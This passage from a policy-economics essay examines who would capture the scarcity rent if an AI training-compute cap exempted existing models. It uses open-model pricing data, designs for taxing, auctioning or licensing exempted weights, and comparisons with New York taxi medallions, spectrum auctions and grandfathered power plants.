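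A cap would do little to remove the free models that already exist. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require large groups of AI chips to be kept in monitored facilities, but it exempts groups of up to sixteen H100s. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, more than twice the size of the Kimi K3 download. A firm could therefore run the model outside a monitored facility on about half a million dollars' worth of hardware. That hardware could not serve many customers, but it would keep a closed model's owner from overcharging the firm.

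Future free models are less certain because developers change their minds about openness, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but the company later backed away from the strategy. The Chinese search company Baidu did the opposite, opening its models after DeepSeek's success.

A cap would give developers a new reason to keep models closed. A developer that expects to replace its weights in six months loses fairly little by publishing them. But if nobody could lawfully train such a model again, publishing the weights would mean giving away an asset for good, and most owners would probably hesitate.

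For the rent to last, though, every owner would have to keep its weights private, because one release would be enough to compete it away. If twelve firms owned comparable exempted models, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of publishing or leaking its weights in a given year, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one did. The 5 per cent is invented, but any small chance per firm would add up to a much larger chance across all twelve.

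### When chips are scarce, chip owners collect the rent

Weights are useless without chips to run them, so the two must share whatever customers pay. The scarcer one gets the larger share.

Suppose that running a job normally costs $1 in chip rental, but there are only enough chips for a third of the jobs that customers want done at that price. The price of a job rises to $6, where demand matches the supply of chips. If several firms own equally good weights, or if the weights are free, firms will bid up the chip rental until it reaches $6 per job, because below that they can still make money on another job. Chip owners then earn an extra $5 on every job and owners of weights earn nothing, even though the law forbids anyone to train another such model.

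If chips were plentiful instead and one owner held all the weights, that owner would pay the ordinary $1 for chips and keep the rest of the revenue. A cap creates rents for weights only if weights are the bottleneck.

Chip ownership is already concentrated. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI also estimates that the top five model developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using between 10 and 15 per cent. That leaves many chips on which others could run free models.

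Developers also pay much of what they earn to the owners of chips and data centres. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue, as the previous section noted, was $16.8 billion. The spending includes research and training as well as serving customers, so it overstates the cost of running Claude.

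The cap itself would change this balance. AI laboratories spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, and a strict cap would end many of these, along with the big training runs. If developers used those chips to serve customers instead, chip rental prices would fall and the owners of weights could keep more of the income. A treaty that also restricted chip production would tend to raise rental prices and reduce the owners' share.

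Google owns both chips and frontier models, so it would be fairly comfortable whichever became scarce. Which one is scarce matters much more to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How many owners each cap would leave

The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would exempt the 50 to 100 models mentioned earlier, many of them open. For higher limits, Epoch AI listed 33 models, also around mid-2025, that it believed had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Twelve developers owned them. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Zhipu, Inflection, Meta, Mistral and xAI had two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco had one each.

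Competition depends on the number of owners, since OpenAI is unlikely to undercut its own models on price. With the limit at 10^24 FLOP, there would be at least fifteen owners, because the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and 01.AI also had models between the two limits.

The list includes Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which anyone can download, so there are already more possible sellers of models at this scale than there are owners.

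Only two entries, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The figure for Claude Opus 4 is a guess, with a plausible range that starts at half that limit. Grok 4, which came later, brings the total to three.

| Cap (FLOP) | Known models above it | Owners | Free copies | Total profit if owners were equal (sole owner: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 50 to 100 | At least 15 | Many | Below 0.06 |
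| 10^25 | 33 | 12 | At least two models | 0.07 |
| 10^26 | 3 | 2 | Unclear | 0.22 |
| 10^27 | None | None | None | No exempted models |

These counts are minimums. Epoch AI named another 22 models that might have passed 10^25 FLOP, and developers have had well over a year to train more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that the middle projection may be too high. But the longer a cap is delayed, the more models it would exempt, and a cap imposed in 2030 would leave far more owners with exempt models than one imposed tomorrow.

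In another respect the table exaggerates competition, because it counts all owners equally. Inflection-2 dates from 2023 and would not take sales from a frontier model today. A larger model isn't necessarily a stronger competitor either. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

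The few serious competitors at the top of the market are very close in capability. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on a general capability index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The four-month lag of open models equals eight points on that index, so a two-point lead equals roughly one month. In July, *Kimi K3*, published in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, had ranked Moonshot's free model third, just behind the best from Anthropic and OpenAI.

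The likely market is closer to two or three closed owners with a free model close behind than to fifteen equal owners. In the quantity model, three equal owners would together keep 0.1875, three quarters of a sole owner's profit. Competition from the free model would then remove most of what they could charge for easier work.

The table also shows a tradeoff for owners of exempted weights. A cap at 10^26 FLOP leaves few owners but does little to hold back newcomers. A cap at 10^24 FLOP holds newcomers back much more, but it exempts over a dozen owners and a large supply of free models. An incumbent would benefit most from a low cap with a short list of exemptions, but no published proposal offers that.

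### What customers pay for closed and open models

The most detailed test of these arguments is Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). Nagle and Yue collected daily prices and usage for the models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and matched this data with benchmark scores.

The price results fit the theory well. The usage-weighted average price per million input tokens was $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, or 87 per cent less. Sixteen companies hosted DeepSeek-V3, an open model, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, although the correlation was weak (−0.23).

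The results on use don't fit the argument that free models would compete the rent away. Closed models accounted for about 80 per cent of the tokens and 96 per cent of the revenue, although open models scored about 90 per cent as well on a test of graduate-level science. Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63 to 88 per cent less than closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores. This is a correlation, and in some versions of their analysis the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

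In one case, Qwen 235B, an open model from Alibaba, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions and programming. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, yet customers still used GPT-4.1 far more. If customers cared only about price and benchmark scores, as in the $10 job above, GPT-4.1 would have lost nearly all of them.

Nagle and Yue simulated every user of a closed model switching to a cheaper and better open one wherever one existed, and average prices fell by about 70 per cent. They put the savings for the whole market at $24.8 billion in 2025, but that is a very large extrapolation from OpenRouter, which handles only about 1 per cent of the market or less.

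They also ran the reverse experiment, in which open models disappeared and their users had to buy the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality. Spending rose by only 1.0 to 3.5 per cent of OpenRouter's revenue, partly because open models had few users to begin with. Developers of closed models also sold small, cheap models that could replace the open ones, so rival owners were already holding prices down at the lower end of the market without much help from free weights.

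Demirer and colleagues reached similar conclusions with data that ran to December 2025. Open models were about 90 per cent cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence, but their share of tokens never reached 30 per cent. The number of companies hosting models grew from 27 to 90 within the year, mainly to serve open models.

By June 2026 open-weight models had overtaken closed ones on OpenRouter, handling 69.1 per cent of the tokens that the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz could classify as open or closed. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on the platform. The price gap also remained. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* found DeepSeek-V4-Pro listed at about a twelfth of the price of GPT-5.5, with comparable benchmark scores.

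This is what the case against scarcity rents would predict, though it happened a year late. But if closed models handled 31 per cent of the tokens at twelve times the price, they would still collect 84 per cent of the revenue. OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to shop around, and Epoch AI points out that most people who use Claude probably don't buy it there. The total AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms is only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, according to Epoch AI.

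### Brand, service and the cost of switching

Those who expect the rent to last can reasonably reply that customers buy more than a model's weights. Nagle and Yue list a dozen or so possible reasons for the loyalty to closed models. Benchmarks may miss qualities that matter at work, such as reliability. Customers can sue a large supplier if something goes wrong, while a small host may not be worth suing. Companies have built their software around the behavior of one model. Some managers wrongly believe that a Chinese model running on an American server sends their data to China. Managers are also unlikely to be fired for choosing a well-known supplier.

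There is some evidence that service matters even when the weights are identical. Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same model as their prices changed from day to day. A host that raised its price by 10 per cent lost only slightly more than 10 per cent of its use, whereas in the price war described earlier it would have lost all of it. Many customers may not have noticed the change within a day, so the result is better evidence about the short run than about a full year.

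Customers also tend to stick with one supplier. More than half of the firms in the Azure data used a single model in a given month, and most of those that used several still gave over 90 per cent of their work to one. Yet the leading models on OpenRouter changed every few months. Customers were evidently much more willing to switch for a better model than for a cheaper one.

A cap might weaken the customer loyalty that keeps closed models expensive today, because that loyalty may come partly from the rapid progress that a cap would stop. Suppose it costs a company $1 million to rebuild its software around a free model, and the change would save $100,000 a month. If the company expects a much better closed model within four months, switching isn't worthwhile. If the same models will be on sale for the next five years, switching saves $6 million for the $1 million spent. Slower progress would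 also give buyers time to learn what the alternatives can do.

Buyers' fear of lawsuits, trust in a supplier and need for reliable service would last longer, and could keep the price of Claude or ChatGPT well above that of a free model for many years. But that part of the premium would exist even without a cap, and owning the weights isn't enough to earn it.

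## The case that the rules decide who receives the rent

The draft treaty lets owners of large models keep using them for free. A legislature could instead sell that right, tax it, force owners to share it, or let it lapse after a few years. Economists and AI policy writers have worked out such rules for chips, robots and computation. If similar rules applied to weights, a cap could make existing models scarce without making their owners richer.

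### Five ways to treat an exempted model

In the earlier example, the sole owner's weights are worth $1.8 billion without a cap and $5.7 billion with one. A free exemption lets the owner keep the whole $3.9 billion difference. It also gives every other developer a reason to finish a large model before the cut-off date, and to spend up to the value of the expected rent to do it. The exemption would therefore start the kind of race that safety campaigners want the cap to stop. Several developers would probably finish in time, and competition among them would then eliminate much of the rent.

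A government could auction permits to run exempted models, as governments have often done with scarce rights such as radio spectrum, but the auction would raise money only if there were fewer permits than models. Suppose five firms own equally good models and the government sells two permits. In the quantity model from the previous section, each of two sellers has a business worth about $2.5 billion, so each permit should sell for near that amount and the state should collect about $5 billion. Because the losers can't use their weights at all, bidders would give up even the quasi-rent they would have earned without a cap. The weights would be nearly worthless, since any of the five models would do and only the permits are scarce.

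But customers then face two sellers instead of five, and the margin they pay over running costs doubles. A government would be raising money by restricting competition, which is hard to defend unless it also wants fewer of these models in use.

A tax lets the state take a share of the rent while leaving all five firms in business. For the sole owner, a 68 per cent tax on income above running costs brings the value of the weights back down to $1.8 billion. Customers pay the same as before, since an owner who keeps 32 per cent of the profit still wants the largest possible profit. A charge on each token would raise the price customers pay, because it makes every sale more expensive for the owner. In the quantity model, a sole owner normally charges a margin of 0.5. If the state charges 0.2 per unit, the owner raises its price by 0.1 and sells a fifth less.

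In April 2026, OpenAI called for higher taxes on corporate income and the largest capital gains, and for a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and other firms. Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, objected that such taxes discourage investment, citing research that links higher corporate tax rates to less research spending and fewer patents. This is a good objection to taxing quasi-rents, because firms train models in the expectation of earning them. It is much weaker against a tax on scarcity rents alone, since no amount of investment could lawfully produce another exempted model. However, the tax office sees only total profit and has to guess how much of it would have existed without the cap.

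A public wealth fund avoids that guess, because its shares rise in value whether the rent goes to weights or to chips. But a fund that bought its shares after the cap became law would pay a price that already included the rent. To capture any of it, the fund would have to buy early or get the shares for nothing.

Under compulsory licensing, the law requires an owner to license its weights to anyone who pays an official fee. Licensees compete until the price equals the running cost plus the fee. If the fee is 0.5 per unit, the same as the sole owner's margin, nothing changes. If it is about 0.087, the owner's weights are worth $1.8 billion, the same as under the 68 per cent tax. But the money that went to the treasury under the tax now stays with customers, who also buy nearly twice as much. The regulator would need to know a good deal about demand to set the right fee.

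The added risk of leaks would alarm a government that imposes a cap for safety reasons. That government could instead leave the file with the owner and require the owner to sell access at a set wholesale price.

Finally, the ceiling could rise on a published schedule, which would give the exemption an end date. The weights are worth about $4.7 billion if the ceiling will reach the exempted model's size in five years, and about $2.9 billion if it will do so in two. Both figures exclude what the model would earn afterwards as an ordinary ageing product. The owner would have a strong interest in delay, because moving the date from two years to five would add about $1.8 billion to the weights' value.

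| Treatment of exempted models | Value of the weights | Who gains from the scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| Free exemption | $5.7 billion | The owner |
| Two auctioned permits for five equal models | Near zero without a permit | The state, about $5 billion |
| 68% tax on income above running costs | $1.8 billion | The state |
| Compulsory licence at a fee of 0.087 | $1.8 billion | Customers |
| Ceiling reaches the model in two years | $2.9 billion | The owner, for two years |

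Except in the auction case, the table assumes a single owner. With many competing owners, there would be less rent to tax or redistribute, and a 68 per cent tax could leave them worse off than they would be without the cap.

### Plan A's ceiling and its published algorithms

*AI 2040: Plan A*, released by AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the fullest published design for a world of limited AI training. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the group. Plan A is a year-by-year story of what governments ought to do. The group is recommending these policies, not predicting that governments will adopt them, but it does intend its account of their effects as a forecast.

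In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and hold back superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Large-scale AI research stops for about six months. Companies then resume training in data centres that both governments monitor, under a common ceiling that rises gradually.

The six-month halt would benefit owners of existing weights. If the illustrative model loses its advantage at 15 per cent a year during the halt and at the usual 100 per cent afterwards, its value rises from $1.8 billion to about $2.5 billion. Once training resumes, the protection mostly disappears, because every firm works under the same ceiling and none owns a model that its rivals are forbidden to match.

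Plan A then helps the rivals do so. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement, describes "total research transparency", under which nearly all code, experiments and training methods become public at once. Anyone may buy computing time in the research data centres and get the same access as the companies' own researchers. The weights stay inside, and everything that leaves the centres has to pass through a connection limited to about one megabyte a second, so a file the size of Kimi K3 would take a week to get out.

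So the weights stay secret while the training methods are public. Secrecy prevents the weights from being copied, but a competitor with enough chips can use those methods to train an equivalent model. The supplement describes better algorithms as the AI companies' main competitive advantage and predicts that this advantage will disappear. In the earlier formula, publication raises δ, which could easily halve the value of the weights. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes roughly the opposite approach by restricting the research itself.

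Owners would keep some secrets even under total transparency. One very rough guess is that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak out in that case, compared with 47 per cent if auditors released only edited reports and 14 per cent if researchers had to live inside sealed sites. Large improvements in training data are harder to pass on than a new model design, and some of the data would stay private, so a firm with unusually good data could stay ahead for a while.

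Another provision works in the owners' favour. Plan A forbids the training of new open-weight models after 2030, although nobody would hunt down existing copies. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, defends most of the plan but counts this ban as a real cost to freedom. (He also co-wrote the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, so he is a friendly critic.)

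The ban would raise the value of closed weights by stopping free models from improving. In the earlier example, a free model worth $9 for a job limited the owner of a $10 closed model to a margin of $1. If closed models improve until they are worth $14, while the best free model still dates from 2030, that limit rises to $5. Alexander suspects that the ban may change little in practice, because he doubts that companies would give away models that cost $10 billion to train. Recent open models cost upwards of $100 million.

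Competing closed models could still hold the margin down, and Plan A is supposed to produce many of them. Its opening describes dozens of companies catching up with the frontier. Alexander reports a more exact forecast that in 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. In the quantity model, ten equal sellers would together earn a third of what a sole owner would. Sellers of unequal size would together earn somewhat more.

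This matters most in the plan's later years. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe a pause in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms the best human experts, that may continue indefinitely if researchers still can't make stronger AI safe. Models at that ceiling would hardly become obsolete. If δ is zero and the other inputs are unchanged, the illustrative weights would be worth $10 billion to a sole owner, but only about $330 million to each of ten equal owners.

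### Permits that put the scarcity in chips and robots

Most of the scarcity in Plan A comes from a cap on the production of robots and chips. Plan A predicts that once AI can do most work, factories will turn out both alarmingly fast. The participating countries therefore confine this industry to special economic zones and limit its total output. Companies bid for permits to build robots or computing power and may trade the permits afterwards. The state pays the proceeds to the public as a citizen's dividend.

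In the scenario, the United States allows 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips in 2032, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. Selling 80 million permits at that price would raise $16 trillion, or about $46,000 for each of some 345 million Americans, which is close to the scenario's dividend of $45,000 that year. The match is partly luck, since the state would presumably sell the robot permits over more than one year and would sell chip permits too. But a rent on this scale could plausibly pay for the dividend without any contribution from the owners of weights.

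In the previous section's example of a chip shortage, chip owners kept a surplus of $5 on every job. Under Plan A, a company that wanted to build another chip would bid most of that surplus away in the permit auction. But if only new construction needs a permit, as the wording suggests, owners of chips and robots that already exist when the cap begins would get a free exemption and a windfall, as owners of weights do under the draft treaty. This windfall would matter less each year, because Plan A lets production quadruple annually and the old stock would soon be a small part of the total.

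*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats these permits as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income. Companies pay before they build, so the charge is harder to dodge than a tax on later profits. A small group still owns the machines, and only the permit income is shared with everyone else.

Their economic model also explains why the authors would rather charge for machines than for AI software. Output requires both physical capital, such as chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. More of one is of limited use without more of the other. Suppose that AI does all the thinking, and that machines and software each start with half of total income. In a simple version of the model's equations, if the supply of software then grows tenfold relative to that of machines, software's share of income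 falls to 9 per cent. In the long run, the machines' share approaches 100 per cent.

A tax on AI services, such as a charge per token, might therefore work well at first, particularly because software's share could rise sharply before machines became the bottleneck. After that, there would be little left to tax. Growiec and colleagues add that owners might avoid the tax by manipulating the price of AI services. For instance, a company that owned both models and chips could charge itself very little for the model and report its profit on the chips.

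How far this applies to exempted weights depends on who owns them. Growiec and colleagues assume that software keeps improving and that its income roughly follows what it contributes to output, and they leave monopoly power unspecified. A training cap slows that improvement. Copies of an exempted model would still be plentiful, but a sole owner could refuse to sell them cheaply, and its share of income need not shrink as Growiec and colleagues predict. Their result applies much better to Plan A's ten or so competitors.

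In the nearer term, Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* agrees with the economist Michael Webb that present AI could drive years of growth, but adds that the full benefits would require more data centres. The owners of those data centres might then receive much of the money.

A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement proposed limiting chips still further, with heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power while algorithms continued to improve. That would hurt anyone holding old weights, because better algorithms would make the weights obsolete and a larger share of the revenue would go to scarce chips.

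Plan A's figures also depend on assumptions about how powerful AI could become. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to one of the plan's critics, says the plan's policies only make sense if AI can become far smarter than people and cause explosive growth. Under an ordinary training cap in the next few years, a permit to build a robot might be worth very little.

### Permits for running a model

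Permits could also cover the use of models. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable allowances for the computation that companies use for AI deployment. They aim to cut emissions and to help academics and smaller companies, who could earn money by being efficient. The proposal does not limit the size of training runs, so it would not by itself make weights scarce.

Combined with a training cap, it would reduce the rent on large exempted models, because these usually need more computation for each answer. In the earlier example, the closed model sold for $10 with a margin of $1. If it needs five allowances per job, the free model needs one, and each allowance costs 10 cents, the closed model becomes 40 cents more expensive relative to the free one, and its owner's margin falls to 60 cents. An efficient exempted model would lose much less.

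How the government hands out allowances determines who gets their value. Many carbon markets, including those of the European Union, China, California and South Korea, give allowances away, largely to stop companies from moving to places with looser rules. Bornstein and Bedi describe two common methods. Under grandfathering, each company receives allowances for a fraction of its own past emissions, so a company that emitted 1,000 tonnes in the base year gets 900 allowances if the fraction is 0.9. Under benchmarking, a company's allowances depend on its current output and an efficiency standard. This method rewards companies that beat the standard.

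Grandfathering AI allowances would give the most to the companies that already run the most computation, presumably including OpenAI and Google. A company could lose part of the rent on its weights but get it back as free allowances. Benchmarking would favour developers of small, efficient models. If the state auctioned the allowances instead, it would keep their value, and a large incumbent would have to pay for every answer its model gave.

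### If a government adopted only part of the plan

Plan A limits the rent on weights through several provisions, and a government could easily adopt some without the others. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government might concentrate power by banning open-weight models without also requiring developers to publish their algorithms, which would spread it. Free models would then stop improving, and closed developers would keep to themselves the methods their competitors needed to catch up. Rivals could still train models of the same size under the ceiling, but they would have to rediscover those methods.

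Alexander also doubts that having companies in several countries would give everyone a choice. When the United States orders foreign companies to block American users, he writes, they comply. If ten companies were spread evenly over four countries and each government shut out foreign services, customers in each country would have two or three sellers. In the quantity model, those sellers would together earn more than twice as much as ten sellers serving the same customers. Technically skilled users might get round the blocks with a VPN, which disguises their location, but most people never would.

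One of Plan A's authors has answered a similar objection from another critic. The author accepted that the two governments might begin with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but argued that every other plan carries the same risk. The author also thought Plan A would still work reasonably well without the open-weight ban. Dropping the ban would make the partial version less profitable for owners of closed weights, since free models could keep improving.

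The reply does not make partial adoption less likely, and the politics seem to favour partial adoption. The transparency supplement itself predicts that the leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch would dislike publishing algorithms, because competitors and rival governments would benefit. A company with valuable closed weights would have good reason to oppose that rule while accepting a ban on new free competitors.

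## What taxi medallions, spectrum licences and exempted power plants show

In 1937 New York City froze the number of taxis and let everyone who already held a licence keep it. The draft treaty would do something similar with large AI models, and the almost ninety years since show what can happen to owners of something the law has made scarce. Radio spectrum, old power plants and free carbon permits are also useful comparisons, partly because governments handled each differently.

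### New York's frozen taxis

The Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020), a panel New York City set up after taxi licences had lost most of their value, reports that at least 16,900 taxis worked the city's streets in the 1930s and that their drivers earned little. The city responded by capping the number of licences at 13,595. Each took the form of a medallion, a metal plate on the hood of the car. Holders paid an annual fee and could sell their medallions to any buyer the city approved.

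At first the limit did little to make medallions valuable. Owners had let about 1,800 lapse by the 1940s, a sign that they were worth little, and after the war a medallion sold for about $2,500. But the number stayed at 11,787 for half a century while the city grew, and by 1985 the price had reached $100,000. The city began auctioning new medallions in 1996. Even so, Bagchi, in *A Tale of Two Cities*, counts 13,587 in 2015, eight fewer than the original limit.

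An owner who didn't want to drive could lease the medallion to someone who did. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Fare and Lease Cap Report* (2013) put this income at $37,000 a year for a medallion in a company's fleet. For an investor who had bought a medallion in 2004 for $313,731, that was an annual return of 11.8 per cent on the purchase price, and the medallion could be sold in 2013 for about $1.1 million. A buyer at that price would earn 3.4 per cent a year from leasing it.

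By the valuation formula used earlier, a steady income of $37,000 a year is worth $370,000 at a discount rate of 10 per cent, or $740,000 at 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, paying $1.1 million made sense only if the income would grow by about 6.6 per cent a year for ever, or if somebody else would later pay more.

The income was unlikely to grow that fast, because the commission capped what owners could charge. The cap for a weekday day shift rose from $103 in 1996 to $115 in 2012, and $10 of that increase replaced a card-processing charge that drivers used to pay separately. The weekly cap for leasing a medallion without a car rose faster, by 45 per cent. The commission's staff acknowledged that at some price a medallion would no longer earn a market return, but they saw no sign that medallions had reached that price.

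Buyers of New York taxi medallions didn't foresee the fall in their value. *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber* (Wyman, 2017) describes a driver who bought a medallion with a partner for $910,013 and expected it to finance his retirement. In three auctions between November 2013 and March 2014, the city sold 400 medallions for about $359 million. One pair sold for $2,420,500, or roughly $1.21 million per medallion.

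### How the apps got round the quota

The quota covered cars that pick up people who hail them in the street. Cars ordered in advance needed a different licence, and the city set no limit on those. The lack of a limit mattered little while such cars mostly served business clients and neighbourhoods that taxis avoided. In 2011 Uber arrived and let anyone with a phone order a car, which made booking a car a close substitute for hailing a taxi.

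By March 2018 there were about 130,000 of these for-hire vehicles, nearly ten for every medallion, and the city was licensing another 2,000 each month. Taxis made 296,000 trips a day, down from 485,000 in 2014, while the app companies made 600,000. The quota on taxis was still in force, but by November 2019 the average medallion sold for $164,518. Two thirds of that year's transfers were foreclosures.

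Trips had fallen by 39 per cent, but that price was 86 per cent below the average for a company medallion at the city's last auction. The formula helps explain the difference. If buyers using a 10 per cent discount rate stop expecting growth, the value drops from $1.1 million to $370,000 before the owner loses any fares. If the lease income then halves, the value falls to $185,000. Most of the loss in this rough calculation comes from lower expectations.

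The apps' share of the blame for the collapse is disputed. In a *New York Times* investigation, Brian Rosenthal found that much of the ruin had causes other than ride-hailing. He reports that Mohammed Hoque, a driver who made about $30,000 in the year he bought a medallion, signed a contract that required him to pay $1.7 million. The task force also lists speculation and risky lending among the causes of the crisis.

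Bagchi tried to measure how much the apps contributed to the fall in medallion prices, using Google searches for "Uber" as a proxy for its adoption. The rise in searches between 2013 and 2016 was associated with a fall of about $275,000 in the price of an individual owner's medallion, more than half of the actual fall over roughly that period. For Chicago, the same method accounts for the whole drop, from an average of $357,000 to $60,000. These are correlations, and Bagchi warns that several legal changes happened at around the same time. Loose credit is probably much of the reason New York's prices rose so high, and the apps are probably much of the reason they fell when they did.

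New York medallion prices peaked two or three years after Uber arrived, so buyers and owners were slow to notice the threat. Others underestimated Uber too. Bagchi mentions a well-known commentator who valued it at $5.9 billion in June 2014, two years before investors valued it at $66 billion. A high price for exempted weights would likewise be poor evidence that lawful models were far from catching up.

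The city was also slow to limit for-hire vehicles. It tried in 2015, when there were about 60,000, and failed. By the time it stopped issuing most new licences in 2018, the number had roughly doubled. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026) counts 103,618 and keeps the pause in place, except for wheelchair-accessible cars. A government with a training cap could face the same choice about whether to extend its limit if small models became good enough to replace the large ones it had restricted. Extending the limit to small models would protect the owners of exempted models as well as the public.

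Medallions were still worth $90,000 to $200,000 in February 2025, according to the taxi commissioner's testimony at a council hearing, reported in citymeetings.nyc's *Current medallion values and TLC's role in the market* (2025). Taxis keep the sole right to street hails in the busiest parts of Manhattan and at the airports, and Bagchi suggests that hailing works unusually well in such a dense city. Exempted weights might similarly keep earning a smaller rent from jobs that nothing else can do.

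### Why spectrum is different from a file of weights

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for everyone else. Spectrum is rival because two mobile networks that transmit on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other. A taxi medallion is also rival, since it can be on only one car at a time. Model weights are not rival, because an owner can copy them for almost nothing and run every copy at once.

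Local law reserved 42 per cent of taxi medallions for individuals who could own only one each, so there were thousands of owners. In the earlier quantity model, that many competitors would make almost no profit. Medallions kept their value because no owner could run a second car on the same medallion, so total supply stayed limited however many owners there were. A training cap leaves each owner of weights free to sell as much as it likes, so the rent on weights depends on there being few serious owners.

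Spectrum is rival, so somebody has to decide who gets it. For decades the US government gave licences away, first through hearings on who deserved them and later, for many mobile licences, by lottery. Some lottery winners promptly sold their licences to phone companies. Congress authorised auctions in 1993. An auction tends to give the licence to the firm that expects to earn the most from it, and the public receives much of the scarcity value that a lottery winner would have kept.

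The largest US spectrum auction so far ended in early 2021. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages commercial use of the airwaves, sold 280 megahertz of the C-band for about $81 billion. Verizon bid about $45 billion of that. These frequencies suited fast mobile internet because they carry a lot of data over a useful distance.

Satellite companies were using this band to deliver television programmes, and several had proposed selling it privately to the phone companies. The FCC instead held a public auction and required the winners to pay the satellite companies' moving costs, plus up to $9.7 billion if the satellite companies left early. This bonus, about an eighth of what the auction raised, was apparently enough to make them leave on time. A government that wanted the rent from exempted models could similarly offer the owners a modest share in return for their cooperation.

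Even at these prices, spectrum has substitutes. A phone company with too little of it can build more masts and reuse the same frequencies over smaller areas. If a licence would save the company $10 billion on masts, it should bid no more than that. Better radios also fit more data into each megahertz, and the FCC can release more frequencies. So far these substitutes have been too slow and expensive to erode the value of spectrum as Uber eroded the value of medallions. An exempted model's value might be less secure, since a better algorithm can spread to other developers much faster than anyone can build masts.

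### Strict rules for new plants, lenient rules for old ones

US clean-air law offers the closest legal parallel to the draft treaty's exemption. Since the 1970s, large new power plants have had to meet emission limits based on the best available pollution controls. Older plants are exempt unless their owners modify them substantially. Such exemptions are often called grandfathering. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviews the effects of "vintage-differentiated" rules, meaning those whose standards depend on when a plant was built.

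A numerical example illustrates his model of the effect. Suppose a plant costs $450 million to build, and upkeep costs nothing at first but rises by $1 million a year. The owner closes the plant when upkeep equals its yearly income. If anyone may build a plant, competition pushes the price of electricity down until a new plant only just repays its construction cost. Ignoring interest, this happens when a plant earns $30 million a year before upkeep. Over 30 years, it takes in $900 million and spends $450 million on upkeep, leaving $450 million to cover construction.

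Suppose a rule now requires new plants to install equipment that raises their cost to $648 million. Nobody will build one until a plant can earn $36 million a year. Once demand pushes the price of electricity that high, existing plants also receive the higher price without paying for the equipment, and they are profitable to run for 36 years instead of 30. A ten-year-old plant's expected remaining income after upkeep rises from $200 million to $338 million. A 30-year-old plant that was due for demolition can run for six more years and earn $18 million after upkeep.

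The evidence supports the model's main point. Stavins cites a study by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue which found that environmental regulation increased the age of power plants by more than 22 per cent between 1969 and 1983. Becker and Henderson found that grandfathering kept open old chemical plants that would otherwise have been unprofitable. Stanton found that some utilities ran their old plants at full capacity in quiet periods and cut back the new ones, because the new plants' pollution controls were expensive to operate.

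The effect on air quality is less clear. Maloney and Brady concluded that keeping old plants open had harmed the environment, but Nelson and colleagues mostly found no significant link between a plant's age and its emissions. For cars, Gruenspecht estimated that strict 1981 standards for new models reduced sales by 2 to 5 per cent in the first five years, as people kept older, dirtier vehicles. For the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been, and they later fell below that level.

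A training cap could have a similar side effect. If new models could not match the exempted ones, customers would keep using the old models for years after their owners would otherwise have retired them. That would be a problem if later methods made new models safer as well as more capable, although owners could still add some safeguards to the old ones through post-training.

Power companies and regulators have also fought over what counts as a major modification. An old plant loses its exemption if a major modification increases its emissions, but not if the work is routine maintenance. The distinction is vague, and in 1999 regulators began cases against several companies that they accused of passing off big upgrades as repairs. Some owners put off useful work for fear of losing their exemption. The draft treaty sets a numerical limit on each post-training run, which is clearer, but there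 could still be similar disputes about whether ten small runs are really one large one.

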